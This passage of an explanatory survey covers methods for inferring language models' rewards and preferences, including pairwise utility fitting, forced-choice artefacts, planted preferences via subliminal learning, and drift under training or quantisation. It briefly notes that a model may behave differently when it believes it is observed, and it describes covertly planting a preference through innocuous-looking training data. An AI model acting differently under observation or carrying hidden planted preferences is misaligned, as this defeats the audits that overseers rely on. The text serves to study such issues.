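| Failure-aware, with true labels to find failures | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, finding failures by itself | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that works without labels separates the texts best but is furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. A reward can rank most texts correctly and still give the wrong sizes for the differences between them. That is a serious fault in a fitted penalty, because forecasts depend on the penalty's size.

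Patel and colleagues also tried the recovered rewards on 10,000 online comments, which differ in kind from the text used for fitting. The failure-aware reward classified 82% correctly and the standard one 77%. When they used the rewards to retrain a model, about 6% of its output was toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard one and 4% with the original classifier.

These tests usefully try the reward in new situations, but only as a toxicity detector and a training signal. They don't check whether it predicts what the original trained model will do in a new situation. They also assume the classifier is correct, so if the model had learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did, a reward that described the model accurately would score badly.

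### Utilities fitted to pairs of outcomes

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". From these choices they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. They assumed that each utility varies around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so that

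$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

The utilities predicted held-out pairs better for larger models. The largest models also had fewer circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which appeared in under 1% of sampled triples. Both checks used the same kind of question as the fitting. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities predicted free answers, but not reliably.

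*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests more directly whether preferences fitted to a model's choices also predict its behaviour. The study fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case. The study then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between utility and behaviour, so utilities that predict one kind of choice very accurately may not predict another.

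### Changing the question

Fitted utilities may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), earlier questionnaires gave different results when researchers changed the language, the order of the questions or the format of the answers. Paired choices seem to be less sensitive to such changes. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and the option labels, and embedded the questions in long software logs. In the two models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

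When a model has no clear preference between two outcomes, its choice often depends on the order in which they are listed. In such cases GPT-4o often picked "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the answers, so a model that always picks "A" counts as indifferent. Averaging improves the fit, and they conclude that picking one letter is how models express indifference. A bias towards a letter would produce much the same pattern, since it would also decide only the close cases. Under either explanation, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict a 50% chance for each outcome in these cases, but in any one prompt the model nearly always picks the outcome with its favoured letter.

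Most of these variations still force the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers with and without a neutral option and found that unequal preferences between countries appeared when the model had to take a side. It concludes that such answers largely reflect the format rather than stable preferences.

This criticism matters most for the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this from curves of the form $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of lives, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted for each country. If $a$ is 0.1 for both countries, a difference in $b$ of only 0.23 produces a ten-to-one exchange rate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time, but it would also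 choose ten lives over one in the same country only 59% of the time. So an extreme exchange rate could come from a strong preference between countries or from choices that barely depend on the number of lives.

One way to tell these apart is to vary a single option in steps against a fixed alternative, as *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does. The forecaster may also need more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's repeated choices mix several orderings, which a single utility for each outcome can't represent. Similar problems affect models that judge on behalf of other people. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that these judgements depend on how researchers ask the question and which model they use, and recommends checking them against those of real people.

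### Planting a preference

Nobody knows the true utilities of a commercial model, so researchers sometimes give a model a preference and test whether others can find it. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the planted preference is for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. An auditor questions the model, through casual conversation in some versions and rapid choices in others, and then has to name the preference. The answer must be specific, so "likes animals" counts as a failure for the model that prefers owls. But the auditor has a large advantage over most forecasters, because they know from the instructions that the model has a hidden preference for one specific thing.

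Planted preferences can also come from training data that seem unrelated to them. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) uses *subliminal learning* to plant a preference for pandas. The researchers told one copy of a language model to prefer pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another copy on 7,500 of these lists, none of which contained the word "panda". To measure the resulting preference, they took the trained copy's answers and subtracted those of control models, which were trained on lists from a copy without the instruction. A forecaster who read the training data for clues would have had no reason to ask about pandas.

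These tests have a known right answer, which most studies of learned agents lack. But a fitted penalty depends on how much a model would give up for an owl, which is harder to measure than whether it prefers owls. A preference that nobody planted may also be weaker than a planted one, or appear only in combination with others.

### Inability, missing situations and later changes

Even with a good method, a forecaster can mistake a model's lack of ability for a dislike. Suppose a model always picks the picture of an otter when it recognises one, but recognises only 10% of otters and otherwise guesses among six pictures. It will pick the otter 25% of the time, so a forecaster will infer a weak preference. With clearer pictures, it might pick the otter nearly every time. If the model avoids pictures it can't identify, the forecaster may conclude that it dislikes otters.

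*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to prefer one of six animals and measures how often the model picks that animal from six pictures. As a check, it separately gives the model the animal's name and tests whether the model can find the right picture. Langosco and colleagues made a similar distinction for movement by comparing how well a path fits an agent seeking a goal with how well it fits a set of reactions with no goal. In a small grid world, this gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, but 7% for an agent that was lost. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

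A preference may also never show in the situations tested. The CoinRun agent's habit of going right became apparent only when someone moved the coin, and the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* can't reveal a preference about something not on the list. Random testing helps only if the relevant situation comes up often enough. If it comes up once in 1,000 tests, 500 tests have a 61% chance of missing it. More data from the old situations may not help, as the proofs about hidden beliefs showed. A model may also act differently when it believes it is being observed, so its choices in tests may not represent its choices elsewhere.

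Finally, further training can change a preference after someone has measured it. Murthy and colleagues tracked the fitted weights of two small language models during training on human or synthetic feedback, using two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of this training. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback did.

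Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a small model's preferences by training it on about 10,000 paired choices to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that the new preferences carried over to questions outside the training set. A developer could make such a change without telling the people who rely on the old utilities.

A preference can change without more training. Developers often *quantise* a model, which means storing its internal numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* compared the panda preference before and after quantisation, quantised the controls in the same way, and reports that quantisation reshaped the preference. Measurements on the original model may therefore be wrong for the version people use, so it is safest to repeat them on that version.
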